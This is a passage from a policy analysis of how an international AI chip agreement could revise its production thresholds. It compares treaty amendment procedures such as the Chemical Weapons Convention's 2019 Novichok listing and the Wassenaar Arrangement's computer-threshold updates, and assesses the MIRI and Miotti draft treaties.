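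Governments have already tried this kind of delegation domestically. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three texts that set thresholds on computing power and let an agency revise them. The EU AI Act gives the job to the EU's AI Office, President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the Commerce Secretary, and California's SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency. Only the EU law remains in force, because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An agency inside one legal system can also overrule objectors, whereas states that sign a treaty usually want to keep the right to refuse changes.

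### Who sits on the body and what it sees

The organisation can hire its own staff, or governments can send experts. The MIRI draft uses staff, under a Director-General whom the Executive Council appoints. At first, the Council consists only of the United States and China. The Director-General serves four years and can serve a second term, but the Council can recall them. Council members also fund the regular budget. A Director-General who hopes for a second term will hesitate to propose a threshold that covers either country's plants. A single longer term, with recall only for misconduct, would make pressure from the Council easier to resist.

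Companies could capture the body too. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at ten large chip and equipment firms, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Nearly everyone who could judge whether an old plant might switch to AI chips works or has worked for one of these firms. American controls on computer exports show what can go wrong, since the government took an industry forecast of server speeds largely on trust. Banning recent industry employees from the body would exclude many people who know the current technology. It is probably better to take evidence from company engineers, publish as much of it as possible, and give them no part in the decision.

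The body will not learn from declarations alone what the threshold misses. Article VI of the MIRI draft would give it some other evidence by coordinating the monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication to installation, including memory, testing and packaging.

Plant owners will worry about where these data go. Article X of the draft tells the body to protect commercial secrets, but it also requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If plants had to report how many working dies they get from each wafer, TSMC's and Samsung's figures would go to the governments of their American and Chinese competitors. Scher and colleagues are probably right that both countries will insist on analyzing the data themselves.

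The draft takes more care with the data that companies use to train AI models. The body's staff can look at these data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and the agreement forbids unauthorised copying. The parties could extend these protections to chip plants. Each government would name a few experts, who could go to a secure room, check the body's calculation against the raw figures and report only whether it was correct. States would then have some reason to trust a new threshold without holding the trade secrets behind it.

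### Four existing procedures

Amending a treaty is normally slow. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment needs a majority of all parties to vote for it and none to vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The same article has a faster route for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, and any change to the list of chemicals must go through it.

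Three other arrangements give experts a role. The Model Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the basis for agreements under which states declare more of their nuclear activities. The Montreal Protocol limits substances that damage the ozone layer. States voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

| | Who prepares a change | Who adopts it | How states can stop it | When it takes effect |
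|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A party proposes, the Director-General evaluates, the Executive Council recommends | All parties by silence, otherwise their yearly Conference | An objection within 90 days sends it to the Conference | 180 days after notification |
| IAEA Model Additional Protocol | A group of experts open to all states | The IAEA's Board | Enough votes on the Board | Four months after adoption |
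| Montreal Protocol | Parties propose, with expert panels assessing the evidence | The parties' meeting, by two-thirds if consensus fails | More than a third of votes, or half of either the developing or the developed countries | Six months after notification |
| UN Register | A group of government experts, about every three years | The General Assembly | Refusal by any expert in the group | In later yearly reports |

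The IAEA's protocol is the closest of these to a chip agreement, because it makes states declare certain factories, such as those that make rotor tubes for uranium centrifuges. Article 16 lets the Board amend the lists of declarable activities and equipment on the experts' advice, and states don't have to ratify the changes. Yet the Board appears never to have used this power since it approved the protocol in 1997, while the countries that export nuclear equipment have revised their own control list many times. Article 16 allows changes but doesn't require anyone to check whether they are needed. A chip agreement should set a date by which the body must report, even if it finds that the number can stay the same.

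In 2003 the UN Register's expert group, which works by consensus, recommended lowering the smallest artillery calibre that states report from 100 to 75 millimetres, and the General Assembly endorsed the change. The 100 mm figure had stood since the Register began in the early 1990s. Reporting is voluntary, so a government that disliked the new number could ignore it, which must have made the change easier to accept. The case is therefore weak evidence that states would agree as readily to lower a binding threshold.

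Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol bind every party, including those that vote against them, and the parties have used them several times to end production of listed substances sooner. But adding a substance requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A similar rule for chips, letting the body change the number but not the unit, would be too narrow because the unit can fail too, as half-pitch did in the American threshold for DRAM. The body should at least be able to propose a new unit through the same procedure.

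### The nerve agents of 2019

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents. Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but using one as a weapon was still illegal because, as the Arms Control Association explains, the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical for that purpose. Adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, would also make states declare them and accept inspections.

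The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the Government of Canada. Russia, which Britain blamed for the Salisbury poisoning, submitted its own on 29 November. Both proposals included the poison used in Salisbury. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports for a network of campaign groups, says the first proposal covered two families of chemicals and the second five.

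The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia did not block it. Canada's envoy said Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break" (Free Malaysia Today, *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison*, 2019). On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian proposal. Many delegations were happy with four of its five families of chemicals but doubted that the last met the criteria for Schedule 1.

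In April, shortly before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* that Russia called the text "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and dismissed one of the chemicals as theoretical. Canada described the objection as obstruction. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal, which Article XV also allows, so a single objection can keep a rejected change under consideration as well as delay an approved one. Both proposals went to the Conference.

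Russia spent the summer in talks with the three sponsors of the joint proposal. In September it submitted a modified version of its own proposal, which, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion. Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* says Russia dropped its objection after states accepted its alternative. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, making the first changes to Schedule 1 since the Convention entered into force in 1997.

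Russia's objection gave it a bargaining position, but it could not have stopped the joint proposal alone, because Article VIII of the Convention allows the Conference to decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if consensus fails. Russia had already lost one vote in the Council and could expect to lose another. The prospect of a vote probably made a deal easier, although the public record is not enough to confirm this. States also got a longer list and a revised version of the entry they had doubted, so the result was more than a concession to Russia.

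### What a year's delay costs

The Director-General notified states of the changes on 10 December 2019 (OPCW, 2019), and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

Without any objection, the procedure would still have been slow. The Council has 90 days from receiving a proposal to make its recommendation, and it used exactly 90 for the joint one. The parties then have 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after notification:

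90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

The joint proposal could therefore have taken effect in about mid-October 2019, nearly eight months earlier than it did.

This may be acceptable for a list of poisons, because the general ban applies in the meantime. A production threshold has no general rule behind it, so no one has to declare a plant just below the number until the number changes, however dangerous its chips have become. The parties could narrow this gap with a general clause requiring each state to declare any plant it knows is making AI chips in quantity. The clause would be hard to enforce, but a state that knew of such a plant and did not declare it would at least be in breach of the agreement.

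The delay also makes the new number old before it applies. If a worrying output is 50,000 H100-equivalents a year when the body meets, and better algorithms again cut it threefold a year, then by the time a change takes effect it will be:

- about 35,000 after four months;
- about 17,000 after 360 days;
- about 8,200 after 600 days.

The body should calculate the number for the date the change is due to take effect, and recalculate it if an objection causes a delay. If it proposed 50,000 because that was right on the day it met, the threshold would end up six times too high in the last case. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who think computing thresholds may need revising every couple of months. At that pace, five or six changes would always be pending under the chemical procedure.

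Some of the waiting time lets countries update their own laws, since a decision in The Hague does not by itself change what a company has to do under national law. An earlier change to the Convention, on transfers of the poison saxitoxin, took effect on 31 October 1999. In January 2000, OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reported that several states were still amending their laws to match. Finland was the first to notify the OPCW of an amended law, which it had timed to start on the same day as the change. Countries could avoid much of this work if their laws referred to the threshold "as currently in force" instead of copying the number, though some constitutions may limit this.

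States also need to know what to declare when a change takes effect. For the 2019 additions, the OPCW had to issue separate guidance on declarations and inspections (OPCW, 2020). A chip agreement could answer the obvious questions in advance, such as whether a newly covered plant must report past production. The plant probably should, because inspectors would otherwise not know how many AI chips it had already made.

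If the threshold falls, 60 days' notice might be enough, because an owner doesn't have to alter a plant to declare it. If the threshold rises, the owners it exempts have nothing to prepare, but the change could still wait 60 days so that inspectors can visit each plant a last time and record its equipment.

### How the MIRI draft would change its definitions

Article III of the MIRI draft has the technical body propose changes to technical definitions, including those for chip production. Under Article XIV, the body "may change" them. Each member of the Executive Council has a veto under both articles, so the United States or China could stop any change.

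The two versions differ in what happens when a government does nothing. If the body only proposes a change, the Council has to adopt it by consensus, and a member can block it by never answering. If the body decides, the change stands until a member vetoes it. The member has to do this openly, and other states will ask why. In an agreement between two rivals, requiring members to object openly may be the most useful thing a technical body can offer, since neither side will give up its veto.

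The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a government could accept a new threshold and then veto it two years later, when it first applied to one of its own plants. The 90-day objection period in the Chemical Weapons Convention would fit here. If neither country vetoed the body's decision within 90 days, the decision would stand, and only a new decision could change it.

It is also unclear whether the body could change the 28 nm figure. Article III covers technical definitions for several articles, including the one on chip production. But the 28 nm figure is in Article II, which is part of the main text, and Article XIV treats revisions to the main text as amendments, which the Council must propose and adopt itself. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the distinction between amendments and technical changes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would solve the problem if the parties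 also moved every number to an annex.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may act alone to immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not rule out issuing the same change again on day 31. Drafters should rule this out, because a Director-General could otherwise keep a temporary threshold in force for years.

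Chip production is not on the emergency list, and there is a fair case for leaving it off. A company can start a dangerous training run within hours, but building a fab takes years. Even if an existing plant switches to AI chips, a wafer usually spends around three months in production, so an emergency threshold would lapse before the first new chips came out. Article VI also gives the body some power over individual plants, since any plant the body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the body is satisfied. If inspectors found AI chips at a plant nobody had thought could make them, they might not need a new definition to act.

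In an agreement that required only declarations, the body would have no such power, so an emergency rule would be more useful there. The rule would have to last longer than thirty days, perhaps six months. It would also need to address the fact that a state cannot take back a declaration. If the Council later rejected the lower threshold, the other parties would still know about the plant. During the emergency, owners could give the body only a plant's location, best process and yearly output, under seal, and the full declaration would follow if the Council confirmed the change.

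A more serious problem is that Article XIII omits the rules on chip production. It requires the body to test AI models that companies train under the agreement, and to use the results to decide whether to revise the rules on training, chip clusters, chip use and research. The tests are just as relevant to chip production. If a model trained with 10²² operations can do what used to take 10²³, a plant making a tenth as many chips may deserve attention. To fix the omission, the parties need only add Article VI to the list. They should also give the body a duty to study plants below the threshold, because tests on models cannot show what those plants can make.

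### A cap with no rule for changing it

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. It recognises that dangerous systems will need less computing over time and that its thresholds are "imperfect proxies". The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

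The text has no voting rule for that meeting and no article on amendments. The states promise only to negotiate in good faith about a future agency that would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds. Until that agency exists, a state that wanted a lower limit could raise the matter every year without ever getting a decision. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so different parties could end up with different limits.

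This would be easy to repair, and the yearly meeting is a better start than the MIRI draft's review conference every three years. But the agency could also lift the ban on the largest systems if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI safely. Because the agency would also do research on powerful AI, it would be judging its own progress, and its staff might want to go further. A body that sets a production threshold should not also run chip plants or buy their output.

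Miotti's treaty sets no threshold for chip plants, but parties would have to report large concentrations of "advanced hardware", meaning powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above the treaty's training limit of 10²¹ operations. If the agency lowered that limit, more chips would count as advanced hardware without a separate decision. This saves work, but people may not notice how many more chips the definition covers. A single H100 at full speed performs 10²¹ operations on 16-bit numbers in about twelve days, though the treaty counts 32-bit operations, which take longer. Given enough time, much weaker chips could reach the limit too. If a production threshold depends on a training limit in this way, the body should have to publish a list of the plants that each change would add.

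### How much power to give it

A technical body can correct a mistake far sooner than an amendment can, and it can consider evidence that no schedule or formula would reflect. But governments lose the assurance that they will never have to follow a rule they did not accept.

This loss is larger for some countries than for others. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China keep their vetoes and can adopt amendments that bind everyone else without further ratification. Other parties may send the Council recommendations, but it does not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues want few countries to hold a veto because this keeps the agreement flexible, and a hundred vetoes would surely make it very hard to change. But the most advanced fabs are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and neither would have a vote at first. For Taiwan, the draft suggests an arrangement like the one under which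 it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would then have no formal say in which of its plants fall under the threshold.

Leaving the agreement would not help a state that objects to a new threshold. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in that time the state must also hand over or permanently disable its covered chip clusters and assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment. Leaving on those terms is hardly an option for a country with a large chip industry, so it should get more of a say before it joins. The parties could let the countries that host declared plants block a change together, for example by a two-thirds vote among them, without giving each one a veto.

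The procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention would suit a chip agreement with many members. It treats silence as consent, gives a state that objects a hearing, and lets a large majority decide despite the objection. If the only members were the United States and China, an objection by either would work as a veto, because there would be no majority to overrule it. The technical body could then only treat silence as consent and publish its reasons, so that a refusal would be visible.

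States can also consent in advance to a range, such as letting the body set the production threshold anywhere between 20,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, with only the parties able to go outside it. Each government would know the worst case when it signed, and could plan for it. However, if a safe threshold starts at 50,000 and falls threefold a year, it will reach the lower limit of 20,000 after only ten months. With a lower limit of 5,000, the body could keep lowering the threshold for just over two years. A wider range lets the body act for longer without going back to the parties, but states have to accept in advance that many more of their plants may have to be declared.

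## Negotiating every change: list updates in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Some governments will refuse to let a technical body change the threshold, even within a range they have approved. They can instead negotiate every change themselves, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do. These 42 states keep a common list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Each state requires its exporters to get a licence for the listed goods. Many entries contain a technical limit that goes out of date, so the members have thirty years' experience of updating thresholds by agreement.

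Wassenaar's members have had an easier job than the parties to a chip agreement would, because Wassenaar's lists only control exports. A government that accepts a limit has to license some of its own companies' sales, but it doesn't have to declare a factory or let in an inspector. China is also not a member, so the states that wanted tighter controls on chips never needed its consent.

### From proposal to law

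Member governments propose changes to the control lists, and an Experts Group discusses them during the year. The Plenary, a meeting of all the members normally held each December, then decides by consensus. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the Arrangement as a voluntary association with no formal way to enforce compliance. A change applies to exporters only after their own government has amended its rules.

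In the profile, NTI also claims that members have no veto over revisions, unlike in COCOM, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced. This can't be literally true if the Plenary decides by consensus. NTI probably means that a government may decline to apply a listed control at home. A member can therefore block a change for everyone, or let it through and then not apply it at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gives enough dates to follow one American proposal, for a new way of measuring computers, all the way through:

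1. In 2004, the US Defense and Energy departments studied the government's own computing needs and ran benchmark tests.
2. In April 2005, the United States proposed a new unit and a new threshold at a Wassenaar meeting.
3. In December 2005, the Plenary agreed.
4. On 3 February 2006, the president sent Congress a report justifying the threshold, as American law required.
5. On 24 April 2006, the threshold took effect in American rules.

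The proposal took a year to become law, which is about as fast as the system allows. A proposal that misses one December has to wait for the next. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the time needed to add a new technology at up to three years. Suppose writing the change into national law takes another eight months, and better algorithms reduce the level of chip plant output that causes concern to a third each year. A threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents that was right when proposed should then be about 900 when the change takes effect.

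### Why officials replaced the unit

By 2004, American officials had concluded that the old unit, MTOPS, no longer separated the computers they cared about from ordinary ones. Cheap processors had gained circuits for multimedia work, which do many quick calculations on short numbers. MTOPS counted these calculations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said overstated a machine's performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. The unit also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security.

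The new unit, weighted teraflops (WT), counts only double-precision operations. These work on long, 64-bit numbers of the kind that scientific simulations need. For a machine with one type of processor:

WT = weight × trillions of double-precision operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. At the agreed threshold of 0.75 WT, a machine without vector processors could do 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations a second before the list covered it, while a vector machine could do only about 0.83 trillion. The bureau called the lower weight a rough approximation.

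People had been suggesting replacements for MTOPS since 1999. Some wanted to include the speed of memory and of the connections between processors, but these measures were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose more of their secret data. The new unit therefore left out memory speed, as the old one had.

Weighted teraflops (WT) would be a poor unit for AI chips. Officials removed short numbers from the calculation because counting them exaggerated a computer's value for simulations, but AI companies train and run their models almost entirely on short numbers. A chip that did only 16-bit arithmetic would score zero WT however fast it was. The unit made sense in 2005 but became unsuitable when the use that concerned officials changed. The same could happen to TPP in a chip agreement, because it suits today's AI chips but may not suit later ones.

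The bureau also had to convert several limits that only the United States applied to the new unit. It looked for a chip that scored exactly the old limit in MTOPS, calculated that chip's score in WT and rounded up. For a limit of 6 MTOPS, it used the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, and got 0.00001 WT. The parties to a chip agreement could use the same method when they want to change the unit but not which plants fall above the threshold. But the result depends on the chip, so they should probably try several.

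### The computer threshold since 2000

The table shows the level above which a computer was on Wassenaar's dual-use list. The figures marked with an asterisk still need checking against that year's list before anyone cites them.

| Agreed | List threshold | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | |
| December 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4.3 |
| Between 2001 and 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS* | 6.8 |
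| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | New unit |
| December 2009 | 1.5 WT* | 2.0 |
| December 2011 | 3.0 WT | 2.0 |
| December 2013 | 8.0 WT | 2.7 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT* | 1.6 |
| December 2016 | 16 WT* | 1.3 |
| December 2017 | 29 WT* | 1.8 |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | 2.4 |

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records an increase in the threshold for high-performance computers from 3.0 to 8.0 WT, and its *Summary of Changes* (2021) records an increase from 29 to 70 WT. The 2022 Plenary updated the controls on these computers again, but its public statement contains no figures.

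The list threshold is separate from the American limit on sales to countries such as Russia and China, which GAO studied, although both were 28,000 MTOPS for a time. A listed computer needs a licence in principle, but a government can exempt some sales. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002), the American limit was already 85,000 MTOPS when the new list threshold of 28,000 MTOPS took effect in the United States, so exporters could send computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS to Russia and China under a licence exception.

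From December 2005 to December 2021, the threshold grew by:

(70 ÷ 0.75)^(1/16) = 1.33, or about 33 percent a year

Computers improved faster. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, the fastest machine did 281 trillion operations a second in November 2005 and about 442,000 trillion in November 2021, an increase of about 58 percent a year. In 2005, the threshold for ordinary processors was a little higher than the speed of the slowest machine on the list. By 2021, it was about a seventh of the slowest machine's speed.

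This comparison probably exaggerates how far the threshold fell behind. Supercomputers get faster partly because their owners buy more processors, whereas a limit meant to exclude ordinary servers should follow the speed of individual processors. The TOP500 also uses speeds measured in tests, while the threshold uses theoretical speed. But the threshold was clearly moving towards capturing too much, even in years when the members got along fairly well.

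The steps were irregular too. The threshold didn't move for four years after 2005, while the 2021 change more than doubled it. The members also raised related limits at different rates. In 2005, they set the limit for computer software and technology at 0.04 WT, using chipmakers' forecasts of what would be in production by the end of 2007. The bureau's example was an Itanium processor running at 4 GHz, but Intel's fastest Itanium in 2007 ran at less than half that speed. By the end of 2014, the software and technology limit had risen 25-fold to 1.0 WT, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to Control Lists 2014* (2014), while the limit for computers had risen only about elevenfold.

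### A limit on chipmaking machines

The same 2014 summary includes a change that matters more for chips, to the rules on lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. The list covers these machines if they can print features below a certain size, which the members lowered from 95 to 45 nm. The members also lowered the limit on the wavelength of the machine's light from 245 to 193 nm, so machines using light of exactly 193 nm were no longer covered because of their wavelength.

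The list calculates the smallest feature as:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens gathers. The best machines using 193 nm light, called immersion scanners, have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nm. This is well below the old limit of 95 nm but just above the new one of 45 nm, so the change took these machines off the list.

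The 2014 decision to stop controlling immersion scanners must have looked routine at the time, because chipmakers had used the machines for years. But engineers can print finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, and Chinese manufacturers later used immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips. Governments that then wanted to restore the Wassenaar controls needed every member to agree, including Russia. The Netherlands, where the manufacturer ASML is based, restricted the machines under its own law instead.

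This is a good argument for making it easier to return exempted plants to declaration than to exempt them. Under a consensus rule, lowering a threshold is harder in practice than raising it. Ordinary business creates steady pressure to raise the threshold, and by the time anyone wants to lower it again, some member may have a reason to refuse. The members have a partial remedy for new controls, which is to let them expire unless renewed. In 2021, for example, they made a control on a type of engine technology valid for three years, so that keeping it would require a new decision. They could also put time limits on exemptions.

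### Waiting for national law

One country's procedures can add months to an update, as US procedures did after the increase of December 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security put most of the other changes from that Plenary into effect in September 2010. According to the bureau, the president's report on the new computer threshold went to Congress only on 7 February 2011, fourteen months after the Plenary, and the bureau put the new threshold into its rules later that year.

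Most of the delay came before the report was ready. Congress required a wait of only 60 days between the report and the change. In 2006, when officials had already done the study for their own proposal, the report went out about two months after the Plenary.

The December 2000 increase had also been slow. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, it took effect in American rules on 5 March 2002, fifteen months after the members agreed on it. The government was faster with most of the changes agreed between 2011 and 2017, publishing its rules five to eleven months after the Plenary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for the December 2014 list, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), came out on 21 May 2015. Its rule for the December 2017 list, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018),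 came out on 24 October 2018. The EU needed almost a year for the decisions of December 2025, which took effect there on 20 November 2026.

Wassenaar has no common starting date for list changes, so the same computer can need an export licence in one member state but not in another for a year or more. This is mainly a commercial nuisance for exporters, but it would be a bigger problem in a declaration agreement, because one state might have to declare its 14 nm plants a year before its rival did. The parties should fix one date for everyone, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and make sure that every national step can be completed by then.

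Governments can also leave a change out of their national rules altogether. In 2006, the bureau found an old limit of 500 MTOPS in a section on how it processes licences. Officials had overlooked it each time they raised the main threshold.

### The record since 2022

In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the members could still agree on new chip controls. They added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers use in their newest processes. They also added two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond.

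Since then, Russia has blocked several additions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure to agree on them to a Russian veto. The European Commission (2025) blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes in 2024. Other members went on to control some items without an agreement, mainly chips, chipmaking tools and quantum computers.

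Some accounts go too far. The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) has Russia "consistently" vetoing additions since 2022, but the members did add some:

- In 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), they agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor.
- In 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), they added technology for making metal alloy powders for 3D printing, as well as spacecraft that fly to the edge of space without entering orbit.
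- In 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras. They also deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

The Plenary statements omit failed proposals, and nearly all the public evidence of Russian vetoes comes from governments that wanted the additions or from people who followed their work. That evidence is convincing, since several governments give the same account and acted on it despite some disadvantage to themselves, but it doesn't show what Russia said about each item or whether any other member had doubts.

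The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, on the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome appeared to be public by 4 December.

Members have found it easier to relax controls than to tighten them. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) lists several relaxations that reached the EU list through the international groups. For example, the limit for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and the general limit for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Russia has little reason to oppose such changes, which ease trade and don't single it out.

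The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, also decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. In the same round of updates, the group tightened its threshold for machines that build DNA, from chains longer than 1,500 bases to chains longer than 500. This is only one case, and the machines may have been less controversial than chips, but it suggests that members can still lower a threshold by consensus when none of them has a strong interest in stopping it.

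The yearly cycle can also stop for reasons other than war. In 2020, the members cancelled all their planned meetings because of COVID-19, and the 2019 lists stayed in force. Their Plenary didn't meet again until late 2022, although they agreed on the 2021 changes without it.

### How states went ahead without consensus

During 2024, more and more governments wrote the blocked controls into their own law. CSIS lists France in February, the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan within three days of each other in September. The controls were similar because the members had already discussed the proposals in detail, so governments could still use the technical work after the veto in Vienna.

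The American rule of 6 September 2024 also gave other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls, by exempting exports to countries with such controls from individual licensing. Eleven countries qualified at first, though not all of them qualified for all 24 technologies.

The European Commission can update the EU's common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or groups such as Wassenaar, and Russia was preventing any such commitment on the blocked items. To get around this, the Commission proposed in January 2024 that the member states confirm they had all accepted the same commitments. The Commission would then treat these commitments as a basis for changing the list.

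They did so on 23 May 2025. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) says the states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This wording ties the new controls to Wassenaar without implying that Wassenaar had agreed to them. The resulting entries appeared in November 2025 with numbers in a new 500 series, which distinguishes them from controls that every Wassenaar member accepts. They cover quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000.

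The member states notified a second group of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the entries took effect on 20 November, 219 days later. Among other items, they cover chips designed for data centres with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density thresholds and the figure of 1,600 match the American limits of October 2023.

Two NVIDIA products show the effect. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and a performance density of about 6.0, so it was below the EU's threshold in 2025 but is covered now. The RTX 4090 graphics card has a slightly higher TPP and a higher performance density, but it stays outside the EU controls because NVIDIA designed it for gamers. The data-centre condition avoids the argument about gaming cards that followed the American rule, but it requires officials to judge what a chip is for.

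The EU can also loosen these controls without Russia's agreement. In 2026, it removed a general control on technology for quantum computers but kept the computers and technology for some of their components on the list.

Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expects Norway, which is outside the EU, to copy the EU's new list into its own. South Korea brought in about 80 updates on 1 September 2026, including advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) by the Korean law firm Yulchon. Yulchon attributes all of them to the international groups, which seems to conflict with the European account that the members never reached consensus on the chip controls.

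Russia gained little from its veto. The EU's sanctions ban exports to Russia of everything on the common list, so the items Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list came under that ban as soon as the 500 series took effect.

### What going ahead gains and costs

The main gain is speed, at least after the first attempt. The EU took 22 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the first 500-series entries, and it spent most of that time finding an acceptable legal route. The second group took only seven months. A chip agreement could avoid the initial delay by stating from the start that some parties may agree to a stricter threshold among themselves.

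The main drawback is that thresholds diverge. For a year, the main American limit covered a chip with a TPP of 5,000, but the EU's did not. Before the 500 series, controls also differed between EU member states, even though goods move freely between them. The Commission's vice-president, Valdis Dombrovskis, warned that a company could send a controlled item to a member state that didn't control it and export it from there. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that small companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

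A smaller group may also have less influence. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but have adopted similar controls. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) calls the lists a global standard. The Arrangement also holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Molnár heads the Arrangement's secretariat and has an interest in promoting its lists, but a list that Russia, India, Türkiye and the United States all accept is easier for an outsider to copy than one drawn up by American allies. CSIS reports that European governments worry about joining a new group that openly targets China.

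The other members can't solve the problem by removing Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and creating one would need Russia's vote. They could start a new arrangement without Russia, but many countries' laws refer to the existing lists. Negotiators of a chip agreement should therefore settle, before anyone signs, whether a state that breaks the rules can lose its vote and who decides.

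### When the blocking state has the plants

States can adopt export controls without consensus because each government decides what leaves its own territory. If Russia blocks a control on Dutch lithography machines, the Netherlands can still refuse to export them. But only the state where a plant is located can make a declaration about it.

In the earlier example of five chip plants, the threshold is 7 nm and plant C makes AI chips at 14 nm. The other parties want to lower the threshold to 14 nm. If plant C's government agrees but a third state blocks the change, plant C's government can still declare the plant and invite inspectors. If plant C's government blocks the change, all the others could adopt 14 nm for themselves, but they would learn nothing about plant C.

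They would have some leverage, because a 14 nm plant needs machines, spare parts and servicing, and most of the firms that supply these are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Those three governments could allow sales only to plants whose states declare them under the lower threshold. This would work best against a country that still buys a lot of foreign equipment, and would do little against one whose plants are already cut off or can use domestic machines. American controls since 2022 have given China strong reasons to make its own machines. The blocking state could also call the restriction a breach of the agreement and stop declaring its other plants.

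A gentler approach is for the willing states to use suppliers' sales records for lithography machines to publish a joint estimate of roughly how many wafers an undeclared plant could process. The records would not show how many of those wafers would be AI chips, but the estimate would at least make refusing look less attractive. The willing states could also keep declarations from their own newly covered plants within their group, so that the blocking state would not receive their trade secrets without sharing its own.

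All this assumes that most parties want the change and one doesn't. In an agreement led by the United States and China, there may be no group of willing states large enough to matter. If China blocked a lower threshold, the United States could still adopt it alone, but it would then declare more of its own plants to a rival that declared no more than before.

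## Deciding what happens when no change is agreed

When talks over a threshold fail, the default rule determines whether plant owners must declare. It also influences the talks, because a government that likes the default has little reason to compromise.

### Who gains from deadlock

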